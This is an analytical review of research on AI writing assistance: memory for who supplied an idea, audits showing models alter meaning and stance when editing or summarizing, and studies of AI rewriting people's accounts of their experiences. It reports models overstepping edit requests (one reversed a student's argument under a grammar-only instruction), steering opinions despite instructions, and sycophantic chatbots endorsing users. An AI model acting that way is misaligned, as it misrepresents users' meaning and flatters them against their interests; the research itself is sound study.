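Someone who knows that a suggestion came from an assistant may not remember this a week later. Psychologists explain this with the theory of source monitoring, which concerns how people judge where their memories came from. *Monitoring what is real* explains that, on this theory, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories aren't labeled with their source. For example, people who remember hearing a news story but have no mental picture of it may conclude that it was on the radio.

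According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, memories of one's own thoughts usually contain fewer sights and sounds than memories of the outside world, and more traces of mental work, such as reasoning or planning. These traces are a useful clue that an idea was one's own, but the clue is misleading when a person has worked hard on somebody else's idea.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested for this kind of mistake without AI. Students sat in groups of four and took turns thinking of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip or a button. They then pictured some of the group's ideas, wrote down three improvements to others, and did nothing further with the rest. A week later they tried to list only their own ideas.

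The students rarely claimed other people's ideas as their own if they had not worked on them or had only imagined them. They did so at least twice as often when they had improved the ideas. It made no difference whether they had adapted an idea to their own lives or to an older person's, so personal relevance doesn't seem to be the explanation. Perfect and Stark had suggested in earlier work that improving an idea is so similar to inventing one that people later remember having invented what they only improved. They also report that the effect persisted when people had a financial incentive to avoid it.

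This result is unwelcome for anyone who hopes to make an assistant's suggestion their own by working on it. The writers who added personal examples to suggested claims were doing what Perfect and Stark's students did when they improved an idea. Adding the examples may have made the essays better and more personal, but it may also have made it harder for the writers to remember who supplied the original point.

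People can also make this mistake with a machine. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" finding words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. They recalled a substantial number of the computer's words as their own. Cryptomnesia is another name for unconscious plagiarism.

### A test one week later

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested source confusion with a modern chatbot. Their 184 participants came up with five short solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic in the oceans or phishing emails at work. They then expanded each idea into a sentence. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, so everyone produced all four combinations of a human or AI idea with a human or AI sentence.

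The difference between the conditions was clear at the time. When participants used the chatbot for ideas, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. Few expected a memory test. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

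| How the solution was made | Source of the idea | Source of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these differences as odds. When people wrote their own sentence about an AI idea, their odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when they worked alone throughout. When the AI wrote a sentence about their idea, the odds were 86% lower. The odds of correctly naming the sentence's source were 65% and 63% lower, respectively.

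The 95% fall is in the odds of correctly remembering whose idea it was, not the share of correct answers. People who worked alone were right about the idea 92.4% of the time, which is odds of about 12 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% leaves about 0.6 to 1, or a 38% chance of being right. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. So people who had expanded a chatbot's idea in their own words claimed the idea as their own more often than they credited the AI.

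They were also confident in these answers, averaging 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, only about five points lower than for solutions they had produced entirely alone. For AI ideas with human sentences, confidence was slightly higher when people were wrong, though the relationship was very weak. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to their actual scores, so a person who got 40 out of 60 right about ideas would typically have guessed about 45.

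Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that, when people recognized a solution, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they were somewhat more likely to attribute ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI.

Part of the pattern may have another explanation. The test showed people the sentences but not the short ideas behind them, and 58% of participants said that writing style sometimes helped them decide. Someone could recognize a sentence as her own and assume that the idea was hers too. That assumption would be right when the idea and the sentence had the same source and wrong otherwise, which is roughly what the table shows.

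Zindulka and colleagues reply that people are barely better than chance at identifying AI text from style alone, so the participants must have been remembering something. This is convincing for who wrote the sentences, but a person who remembers writing a sentence could still wrongly infer that she thought of the idea. This affects the researchers' advice to use AI for both stages or for neither, because a consistent routine might make people's guesses correct without improving their memory.

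The distinction may matter little to a diarist. When she rereads an entry in December, she will also see a finished sentence in her own style and no trace of how it began. Assistants that imitate a user's style, as Gmail's now does, could make it harder to remember who wrote what by removing one of the clues people rely on.

Forgetting where an idea came from is sometimes harmless. Few people can say who taught them that Lima is in Peru, but they are no less entitled to believe it. But the diarist's entry about her own feelings is credible largely because she wrote it. If she forgets that the app proposed "overwhelmed", she may later treat the word as her own first-hand account of how she felt. She also can't apply Christman's test of whether she accepts how she came by a belief if she is wrong about how she came by it.

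### What a record can restore

An obvious remedy is to record a text's provenance, meaning the history of who or what contributed each part, instead of relying on memory. Examining the finished text is a poor substitute. *Humanly* (2026) points out that software that estimates whether a text looks AI-generated can't distinguish a person's draft that AI polished from an AI draft that a person edited. It also describes a platform that logs the writing process and issues a certificate at the end.

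Several other tools keep more detailed histories. For *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), Hoque, Shelton and colleagues built an editor that colors AI-written text orange and AI-influenced text green, and shows a timeline of the writer's requests beside the text. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes faint highlighting or margin marks that remain in the finished document, so that writers can return to passages they adopted and rework them. If "overwhelmed" had such a mark, the diarist would at least know in December that the word was not originally hers.

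A single label of "human" or "AI" can't adequately describe a passage that both have revised. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a paragraph that an author drafts, AI proofreads, the author rewords, and AI shortens. Xiao's system, Reactant, stores each request with the text before and after it, and traces individual words through later revisions. It can show that somebody asked for a shorter sentence and which words were removed as a result. Xiao notes that the record doesn't prove the AI understood the request, and that the AI itself reports the links between old and new wording, which the system checks only for consistency with the saved versions.

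Records like these could correct many of the mistakes in the memory experiment, where the software had stored the source of each idea. They could also help people while they write. Hoque and colleagues had thirteen creative writers try the HaLLMark editor and found that it encouraged them to evaluate the AI's help from the beginning and gave them a sense of control and ownership. Encouraging evaluation is more valuable than giving a sense of control, since the people with biased autocomplete also felt in control.

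Ideas that enter the writing without any of the assistant's words are harder to record. The reviewer who rejected a suggested compliment about a film's writing, and then criticized the writing, typed every word of the criticism, so a tool that tracks only requests and accepted text would count it as entirely human. Hoque and colleagues found that one academic association, the ACL, already asks authors to acknowledge new ideas that came from AI even if they used none of its text. To comply, an author would need a record of everything the assistant had shown, including what the author ignored. The software in the social media experiment kept such a record, so it is technically possible.

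Even a complete record can't show what a person would have thought without the assistant. Suppose the log shows that "overwhelmed" appeared two seconds after the diarist typed "I felt", and that she accepted it a second later. She might have been about to type the same word, a few seconds away from "envious", or about to stop writing. Zindulka and colleagues accept that any account of sources will be incomplete and advise teachers and reviewers not to demand certainty where there is none.

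A log also can't restore her experience of having worked something out. If she consults it, she learns about her own thinking from evidence that anyone else could read equally well. Such a log is also awkward to keep for a diary, because to be useful it would have to include the sentences she deleted, including any she deleted because she didn't want them to exist.

### Ideas about the world and memories of a life

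Neither of these studies tested people's memories of their own lives. Bhat and colleagues' participants gave opinions about social media. Zindulka and colleagues deliberately chose problems that wouldn't provoke an emotional response, and they asked who had produced a solution.

Events a person has lived through could be harder to confuse, because memories of them usually contain more sights, sounds and other details than memories of a proposal about ocean plastic. But people can still misremember them. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people who had only watched someone perform an action later claimed to have done it themselves. It also describes "imagination inflation", in which imagining that something happened in their past, such as a medical procedure in childhood, makes people more inclined to believe that it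 did.

The diarist is unlikely to forget that she was at the dinner or that Ruth announced a new job. Her explanation of why she left is more vulnerable because, like the short ideas in the memory experiment, it has no color or sound. An experiment could test this by having people write about a recent evening while an assistant suggests words for their feelings. A month later, the researchers would ask them who had supplied each word and, separately, how they had felt that night. People might forget who supplied the words but correctly remember how they felt, in which case forgetting the source would have done them little harm.

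## Audits of how models change meaning when they edit and summarize

An assistant that tidies a finished draft may change the writer's meaning, even though she has already worked out what she wants to say and its suggestions can no longer interrupt that process. Researchers can audit this by comparing the original text with the model's version, without relying on anyone's memory or self-report.

### Essays written before ChatGPT

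In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared models' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars with the writers' own revisions. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and asked for five kinds of revision, from grammar corrections to an expansion of the whole essay.

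The models changed the text far more than the students did. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure that rises as the words in two texts diverge. Claude Haiku, which changed the text least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5 percent.

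Changing an essay more isn't always worse. A student with a page of expert comments and other homework may do less than the comments ask for, so the students' revisions are a good guide to how the writers would have revised their essays, but not to what would have improved them.

One of Claude Haiku's edits is harder to defend because it reversed a student's reasoning when the instruction was to correct grammar. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. There was nothing wrong with the grammar, but the model changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, dropped "perhaps", and added that this holds until the cars can arrive efficiently. The result makes little sense, since a country has less cause to wait if the benefits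 outweigh the drawbacks.

The model also received the expert's comments, which could concern claims and evidence as well as wording. A request to fix only the grammar is confusing when it comes with a note asking for better reasoning. That might explain the added material, though it hardly explains the reversal. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count.

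### What a shift in an embedding means

Their main measure of meaning is the sentence embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the change from a first draft to a second as an arrow between two points. A long arrow means that the text changed a lot, and arrows that point the same way mean that two texts changed in a similar way.

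The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were long, nearly parallel, and ended in a region with no human essays. Abdulhai and colleagues got similar results with other embedding models and prompts.

Embeddings reflect vocabulary and tone as well as claims, so this result does not prove that the models pushed everyone toward the same opinion. The table gives rough expectations, not measurements, for three edits of the sentence "I left because I envied Ruth."

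| Edited sentence | Likely shift in the embedding | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I left because I didn't envy Ruth. | Small, since most of the words are the same | Reversed |
| My early departure stemmed from envy of a friend's professional success. | Larger | Slight |
| I left because I was tired. | Larger | A different cause |

To draw the arrows on a page, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce each list to two numbers. This method keeps the directions in which the texts differ most, so if the biggest difference in the collection is between student prose and polished machine prose, the picture will mostly show differences in polish.

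The parallel arrows are good evidence that models from three companies push different writers toward the same style, but weak evidence about how many essays ended up with a different argument. To find that out, someone would have to read both versions of each essay and write down what each one claims, preferably without knowing which came first.

### Essays written with a model available

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated less than 40 percent of their text with the model, and some refused to use it. The remaining 27 were heavy users.

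Another model sorted the essays by the answer they gave. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. If 30 percent of the unaided essays were neutral, for example, about 51 percent of the heavy users' essays would be. The paper's introduction calls this "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", which a reader could easily take to mean that 70 percent of the essays changed stance.

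People chose whether to become heavy users, so this comparison isn't fully randomized. Someone with no strong view about money has less to write and more reason to hand over the job, and might have written a neutral essay anyway. Random assignment should have put about the same mix of people in the groups with and without access, so if undecided people tended to become heavy users, the remaining light users should be more opinionated than the people who wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues report that light users' essays resembled unaided ones in their embeddings, and that the two groups rated their essays similarly, but neither result settles whether their stances differed. The cleanest comparison would be between all 55 people with access and all 45 without, though the light users would dilute any effect and make it harder to detect in such a small study.

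Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays fail to convey what people think. Showing this would require a record of what they thought beforehand, and a neutral answer to this question may be the most accurate one. The evidence is better on psychological ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own. Heavy users said that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, so unlike most people with biased autocomplete, they had noticed that something was missing. They were still about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else.

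Models sometimes make opinions sound stronger rather than blander. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the models were given the writer's position as a rating, bullet points or a full paragraph. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the same people to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident, when AI had helped. Perhaps models tend to survey both sides unless they are given a position, which they then argue more forcefully than the writer would.

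### Posts on contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, tested whether models change the opinions expressed in the text they work on. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, they had nine models improve old Twitter posts and turn single-sentence arguments into new posts, on 13 topics in all. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning.

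They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), based on whether its embedding was closer to those of typical posts against or in favor. The main analysis excluded edits that switched a text to the other side, since few people would publish them. It therefore measured only shifts within a side, such as a lukewarm supporter sounding keen or a firm opponent sounding hesitant. They illustrate this with an imagined post in which "AI might be a useful tool" for education becomes "Let's embrace the potential of AI".

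Models from different companies leaned in similar directions. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* reports that the models' edits favored positions such as gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism, and pushed against others such as atheism and the death penalty.

Some of this may reflect a more positive tone rather than a political lean. One model, Gemma 3 12B, moved the Twitter posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A model that makes most posts sound more positive would produce that pattern, because positive posts tend to resemble posts in favor of something. The exceptions suggest that tone isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers added ideological instructions, the scores moved as expected, and a conservative instruction weakened or reversed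 the lean toward abortion rights. The scores therefore do reflect opinion, though probably positive tone as well.

A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of its edits; the two were only moderately correlated, at 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a favorable view when asked but edited posts in the opposite direction. A company that tests its model only by asking it about politics could miss bias in its edits.

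### An instruction behind "Explain this post"

The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that makes the chatbot Grok give background on another user's post. The post itself doesn't change, but readers see it in a new context. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using the instructions X has published for it. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion from 2016, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and had another model classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

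Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38.

These figures alone don't prove that Grok was unfair, because the two sets of posts may have made different kinds of claims, and supporting information can be true. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time, a more convincing test because it used the same posts each time. Without the guideline that asks for answers "challenging mainstream narratives", the gap was no longer statistically significant. Including it raised the gap by about 20 points.

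Models generally shifted posts about abortion toward abortion rights when editing them. One line of instructions that most readers will never look up was enough to make Grok's explanations lean the other way.

### From one post to a network

A slight lean in one post hardly matters, so Tsirtsis and colleagues calculated what might happen if many people's posts leaned the same way. They adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly updates their opinion like this:

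new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts they see

Here *s* is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. The AI enters by altering the posts before other people read them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone starts with an opinion of 0.40 and a stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, nobody's opinion would change. If an AI shifts every post a tenth of the way toward 0.80, a post at 0.40 reads as 0.44. Readers move to about 0.43 and write their next posts from there, and the AI shifts those posts too. Opinions eventually settle at about 0.48, so everyone has moved nearly twice as far as the first edit's 0.04.

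The researchers also used the changes they had measured in Gemma's edits to run simulations on real networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users. When 60 percent of users let the model edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the initial bias, the largest ratio among the settings they tried. The shift could still be fairly small if the initial bias was small.

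The simulation assumes that people who use the AI always post its version, that their readers take each post at face value, and that opinions change according to the equation. These steps are the hardest to establish. Experiments with people support the original equation, but nobody has tested the version that includes AI. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its tool for improving posts, which was the paper's leading example.

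### Does European law cover this?

The EU's AI Act applies to some of these edits, so the University of Oxford is only partly right to describe this as a form of influence that regulation "does not yet address".

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the text their systems generate or alter, in a form that software can detect. The article, reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, exempts "standard editing" and output that does not substantially alter the user's input "or the semantics thereof". In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) counts grammar correction and translation as exempt, but says that providers must mark summaries and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty began on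 August 2, 2026, or on December 2 for systems already on the market.

People need software to detect the mark, and it shows only that AI was involved, not whether the edit made a post friendlier to gun control. The Act requires a visible label only on text that someone publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it. These rules don't cover people who use AI in a purely personal capacity, so someone who uses it at home to polish a post about the death penalty doesn't have to label the post.

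Tsirtsis and colleagues also consider the rules on systemic risk in the AI Act and in the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. They doubt that a slight lean in edited posts would count as a systemic risk, though they accept that evidence of an effect on voting or public debate could change this. They seem to be right that no rule clearly applies to the direction of edits, but their broader statement that existing frameworks are "powerless" goes too far now that the marking duty has begun.

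The exemption for grammar is hard to apply because it depends on whether the meaning changed. The edit that reversed the student's reason would probably not qualify, even though the request was only for grammar, and a provider would have to notice the reversal to know that the text needed a mark. The guidelines also exclude very short outputs such as single words, so nobody has to mark "overwhelmed" if an assistant suggests it and the diarist accepts it.

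### Summaries that change the tone

Researchers who audit summaries have to decide which omissions count as distortion. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) counted a summary as changed if its overall sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) differed from the original's. This happened in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged across the models they tested.

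Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) gave a fuller breakdown in an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* It covered four models, 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Most changes were to or from neutral, and the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or the reverse, occurred in about 2 to 4 percent of review summaries and less than 1 percent of interview summaries.

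A change in sentiment isn't always a mistake. In the paper's own example, a reviewer calls a tablet fun and useful and lists several things to love, then complains about storage, speakers and battery life and decides to return it. Another model rated the review as neutral and the summary as negative. But the summary mentions the good points and the return, so a shopper who read only the summary would learn the reviewer's verdict.

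The researchers also counted summaries that resembled the first third of the original noticeably more than the middle. The figure in the final version of the paper was 10.12 percent. Again, this may be harmless if the writer put the main point first, but it would be a problem for a review that opens with praise and ends by saying the customer returned the product.

Telling the model to be fair did not reliably help. In the earlier version, one instruction asked for an unbiased summary that left nothing out and kept the sentiment of the text. With one of the Llama models, this instruction raised the share of review summaries that changed the sentiment from 14.5 to 15.2 percent, and the share that favored the opening from 7.0 to 22.9 percent. Instructions to preserve meaning also failed to prevent the shifts in the Twitter posts. Users who add "don't change what I mean" to a request should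 probably still check the result.

### Summaries that add an interpretation

A summary can keep the original's tone and still suggest how to interpret the events. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call a summary framed if it presents events through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by assigning blame, using evaluative words, or emphasizing some facts over others. One BBC article reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. The human summary gave roughly that finding, while a model's summary said the country had been "hit by a growing scandal", which is compatible with the facts but also conveys a judgment about how serious they are.

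Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, and three GPT models voted on whether each was framed. An expert checked 320 of them, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The expert found framing in 77.8 percent of the summaries the models had labeled framed and in 16.3 percent of those they had labeled unframed. The researchers used these figures to correct the totals. If the models labeled 60 percent of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 77.8 + 0.40 × 16.3, or about 53 percent.

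The corrected rate for human summaries of political news was also about 53 percent, and nearly all the more capable models exceeded it. Many of the larger models also exceeded the human rate in health and science, where people framed only 31 percent of their summaries. Smaller, older systems often scored below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey much of an interpretation.

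The human figures show that journalists frame things constantly, and a summary with no emphasis at all may be impossible. The study recorded whether each summary was framed but not whether the model had added the framing, so some summaries may have repeated an interpretation from the article. The study is better evidence that models interpret the news at least as freely as people do than that they distort it.

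### Readers who decided differently

For the final version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues also tested readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, for items such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The researchers describe this as 32 percent more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means readers of the summaries were about 62 percent more likely to say they would buy.

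The size of the effect depends a lot on the researchers' choice of summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier audit, only about 1.4 to 2.2 percent of review summaries made that change. Changes from positive to neutral were more common, and would presumably discourage buyers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but it doesn't show how often ordinary summaries do. The decisions were also hypothetical, and none required readers to reconsider anything about themselves.

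### Accepting or rejecting an edit

Apart from the experiments with writers and readers, these audits show only that the text changed. The students never saw the edits to their essays, and the people who wrote the Twitter posts never approved the new versions. If they had seen the changes, any of them could have rejected them. For example, the student who thought the cons outweighed the perks would only have had to notice the swap and change it back.

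People don't always use that chance. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers left most of the AI paragraphs unedited, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to one they had just written. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI may have found better words for what they already thought, or they may have read a firmer version of their opinion and decided it had been theirs all along. Only the second would be a change of belief, and the preference alone doesn't show which happened.

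Most of the writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning, once before editing and again before choosing, that AI tends to do this. They edited no more than the others and preferred the AI version about as often. Perhaps they thought clearer writing was worth seeming more extreme, or perhaps the warning was as hard to act on as the ones about biased autocomplete.

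An assistant could make its changes easier to find by showing each one next to the original words. A summary of the diarist's year has no matching original sentences, so the nearest equivalent would be to link each line to the relevant entries, including those that don't fit.

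## Studies of people whose own experiences are reframed by AI

A few studies come much closer to the diarist's situation than those in which models edited essays and posts, which were seldom about the writers' own lives. Researchers asked people to write or talk about something that had happened to them, such as a quarrel or a stressful week, and gave them an AI's version of it or opinion about it. They then asked the participants how they saw what had happened.

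### How software automates a therapist's technique

Cognitive reframing assumes that people in distress often describe events more harshly than the facts justify. A client who says "I failed the exam, so I'm a failure" is judging her whole character by one result. The therapist helps her notice this, asks what evidence supports her conclusion, and works with her toward a fairer thought that she can believe. She does much of the work herself, and she can object at any point that the therapist has misunderstood.

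Yang and colleagues' tool gives both sides of this conversation to GPT-4o. Their instructions include a worked example about someone who no longer sees the meaning of their research. In it, they label this thought as possible "all-or-nothing thinking or catastrophizing", ask whether the research really has no meaning or just feels hard at the moment, suggest that the feeling may be temporary, and look for underlying values such as creativity. The finished sentence is about seeking "meaningful experiences and connections" in daily life while pursuing professional goals.

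By then the complaint about the research has disappeared. A therapist would have asked the question and waited for the person's answer, which might have been that the project really was pointless. The model generates both the question and the answer from the text alone. It is also instructed to make the result "more positive, motivating", so it is less likely to produce a reading in which the person is right to be upset.

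Showing users these hidden steps might help, but only if the display matches what the model did. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that displayed a short statement of its "thinking" for five seconds before giving advice on a personal problem. Some people saw a statement about being supportive, some saw one about relying on expert knowledge, and some saw none. The chatbot generated its advice from the same instructions each time, but people found it warmer after the supportive statement and more competent after the expert one. A reframing tool that displayed a reassuring summary of its method could win trust in the same way without making its reasoning any easier to check.

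### One hour with a rewritten story

In the summer of 2024, Yang and colleagues asked 28 people to write for 10 to 15 minutes about a recent stressful experience, as if in a journal. The participants rated their mood and their text before and after reading the AI's version. They then highlighted, crossed out or edited parts of that version while thinking aloud, and talked to an interviewer.

| What participants rated | Scale | Average change | How many changed in that direction |
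|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings, such as upset or ashamed | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 17 of 28 |
| Positive feelings, such as inspired or determined | 1 to 5 | +0.05 | 9 of 28 (8 went down) |
| Intensity of the main emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| "This text represents my current self" | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| "This text represents my aspired self" | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
| "I identify this text as my own writing" | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

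The counts for negative and positive feelings leave out changes smaller than half a standard deviation. Most people felt less bad, but on average they felt hardly any more inspired or determined. The new text was closer to who they wanted to be and further from who they thought they were.

The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement in mood came from the reframing. Participants first rated their mood straight after a writing task with instructions to "really let go and explore your deepest feelings". Their mood was probably near its lowest point then and might have recovered after any quiet ten minutes. A comparison group could have reread their own entries, or read a version with better grammar and the same interpretation.

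The fall in ownership is not a measure of harm, since participants who said the AI's version was less their own writing were correct. They had just written the first text themselves, so their ratings of it were almost certainly close to 5. If everyone had given it a 5, the average for the AI's version would be about 3.1, near the middle of the scale. That seems quite high for a text composed by a machine, though the AI's version did restate a lot of what participants had written.

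Of the 28 participants, 27 were graduate students. All were under 35, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. Narrow samples like this are a common weakness in the field. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI tools for tracking or reflecting on emotions and found that the participants were mostly young and recruited around universities. Researchers most often used GPT-4o and its smaller versions, and only one study used GPT-5, so the research is also well behind the assistants people now have.

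Yang and colleagues saw each participant only once, so they don't know whether the relief lasted until the evening or whether anyone later told the story the way the AI had framed it.

### A useful word and an unwanted happy ending

The interviews are more informative about self-understanding than the ratings are. One woman had written about the difficulties of a past relationship. The AI's version used the word "beneficial", and she told the interviewer, "Before reading this sentence, I had not thought about my relationship in that way." She then began to consider what the relationship had given her. This looks like a real gain, and she seems to have made it by thinking about the relationship, not just by accepting the AI's description. The study could not check whether the relationship had been good for her.

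The same woman objected strongly to another part of the AI's version, which moved on to solutions and wrote them as "I" sentences. She responded, "Why are you trying to be me?" She wanted to decide for herself how she felt and what to do, and said she would have been more receptive to several options.

Another woman had described a stressful episode in detail, with metaphors for what she felt at each moment and the worry she carried until the very end. The AI compressed this into a story that ended happily and, as she put it, "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". For her, the experience had consisted mostly of not knowing how it would end, and a reader of the new version would never learn that, though she did not complain that the ending was false. Although the AI tidied the story rather than the woman herself, Goldie's warning about tidy endings applies to her case almost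 exactly.

Reframing also works badly when the unhappy thought is accurate and there is no distortion to correct. One man's visa status prevented him from visiting his family. The AI rewrote his thought to say that he could find ways to stay connected, which he dismissed as "empty talk". He also said that the text made him feel inadequate, because it implied that he should have steps he could take when he had none.

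One participant edited a passage in which the AI had written that they would "commit" to embracing their identity and values. They did not feel confident enough to say that aloud. On Moran's account of avowal, the edit concerned more than tone, because only the participant could make that commitment. A diary that an AI rewrites in the first person can contain many commitments its owner never made.

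### A mirror, another self or a stranger

Yang and colleagues found that participants thought about the AI's version in three main ways. Some described it as a mirror that reflected their own thoughts in better order. One participant found writing tiring because it meant feeling something and phrasing it at once, and said reading the AI's version left more attention for the experience itself. Another, who came from a conservative country and had met judgmental mental health professionals, found that a first-person text was like hearing one's own thoughts without judgment.

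Some participants saw **another self**, usually a more positive or capable one. This could be motivating. One participant read the text aloud and felt it affirmed things they would now do. It could also be alienating. Another participant compared it to watching themselves act in a television drama, and said that so much positivity made their "dark side seem even darker".

Others treated the AI as a **social actor**, a separate party giving advice. They judged it as they would a friend, a psychologist or a stranger, and were often dissatisfied. One woman said that a friend who tries to cheer you up when you just want to complain can be patronizing. Another participant did not care what the AI thought, "because it doesn't think".

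Several participants described more than one of these perceptions, so the perceptions don't divide people into three kinds. Yang and colleagues think the perception depended on how closely the text matched the person's view of themselves. A close match felt like a mirror, a partial match like another self, and a poor match like an outsider. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews, and the researchers did not test it by varying how close the match was.

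*AI-Mediated Self*, a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, describes a similar range. It arranges relationships between people and AI by closeness, from fully separate to merged. The stranger would be near the separate end and the mirror near the merged end. The review sorts the risks into four areas: agency and autonomy, identity and authorship, relationships with others, and the making of meaning. It covers only selected publications in human-computer interaction, up to July 2025, on systems ranging from simple scripted chatbots to language models. It therefore describes how researchers in that field think about the problem but doesn't measure how often people are harmed.

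Seeing the AI as a mirror was the most comfortable perception, but it may deserve the most caution where epistemic autonomy is concerned. A person who thinks she is reading her own thoughts has little reason to check them, whereas someone who sees a stranger's advice will at least ask whether the stranger knows what happened. The AI in this study had also been instructed to be positive.

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang and colleagues suggest that a tool meant to act as a mirror should only acknowledge and organize what the user wrote, and that very different perspectives should come in a second-person voice. Several participants had asked for this, including one who was open to suggestions from another voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". But the researchers also recommend imitating the user's tone, because this makes people feel more ownership of the text. That could be a disadvantage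 when the interpretation is new, since participants recognized words that were not theirs partly by the unfamiliar tone.

### Advice about a real quarrel

The best evidence from a proper comparison that an AI changed how people judged themselves comes from research on sycophancy. The work described above doesn't show this with such a comparison. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what the user had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

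Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed people four example conflicts and asked them for a similar one from their own past. They explain in the preprint that they chose ambiguous situations so that people's views could change, and kept the stakes fairly low to avoid distress.

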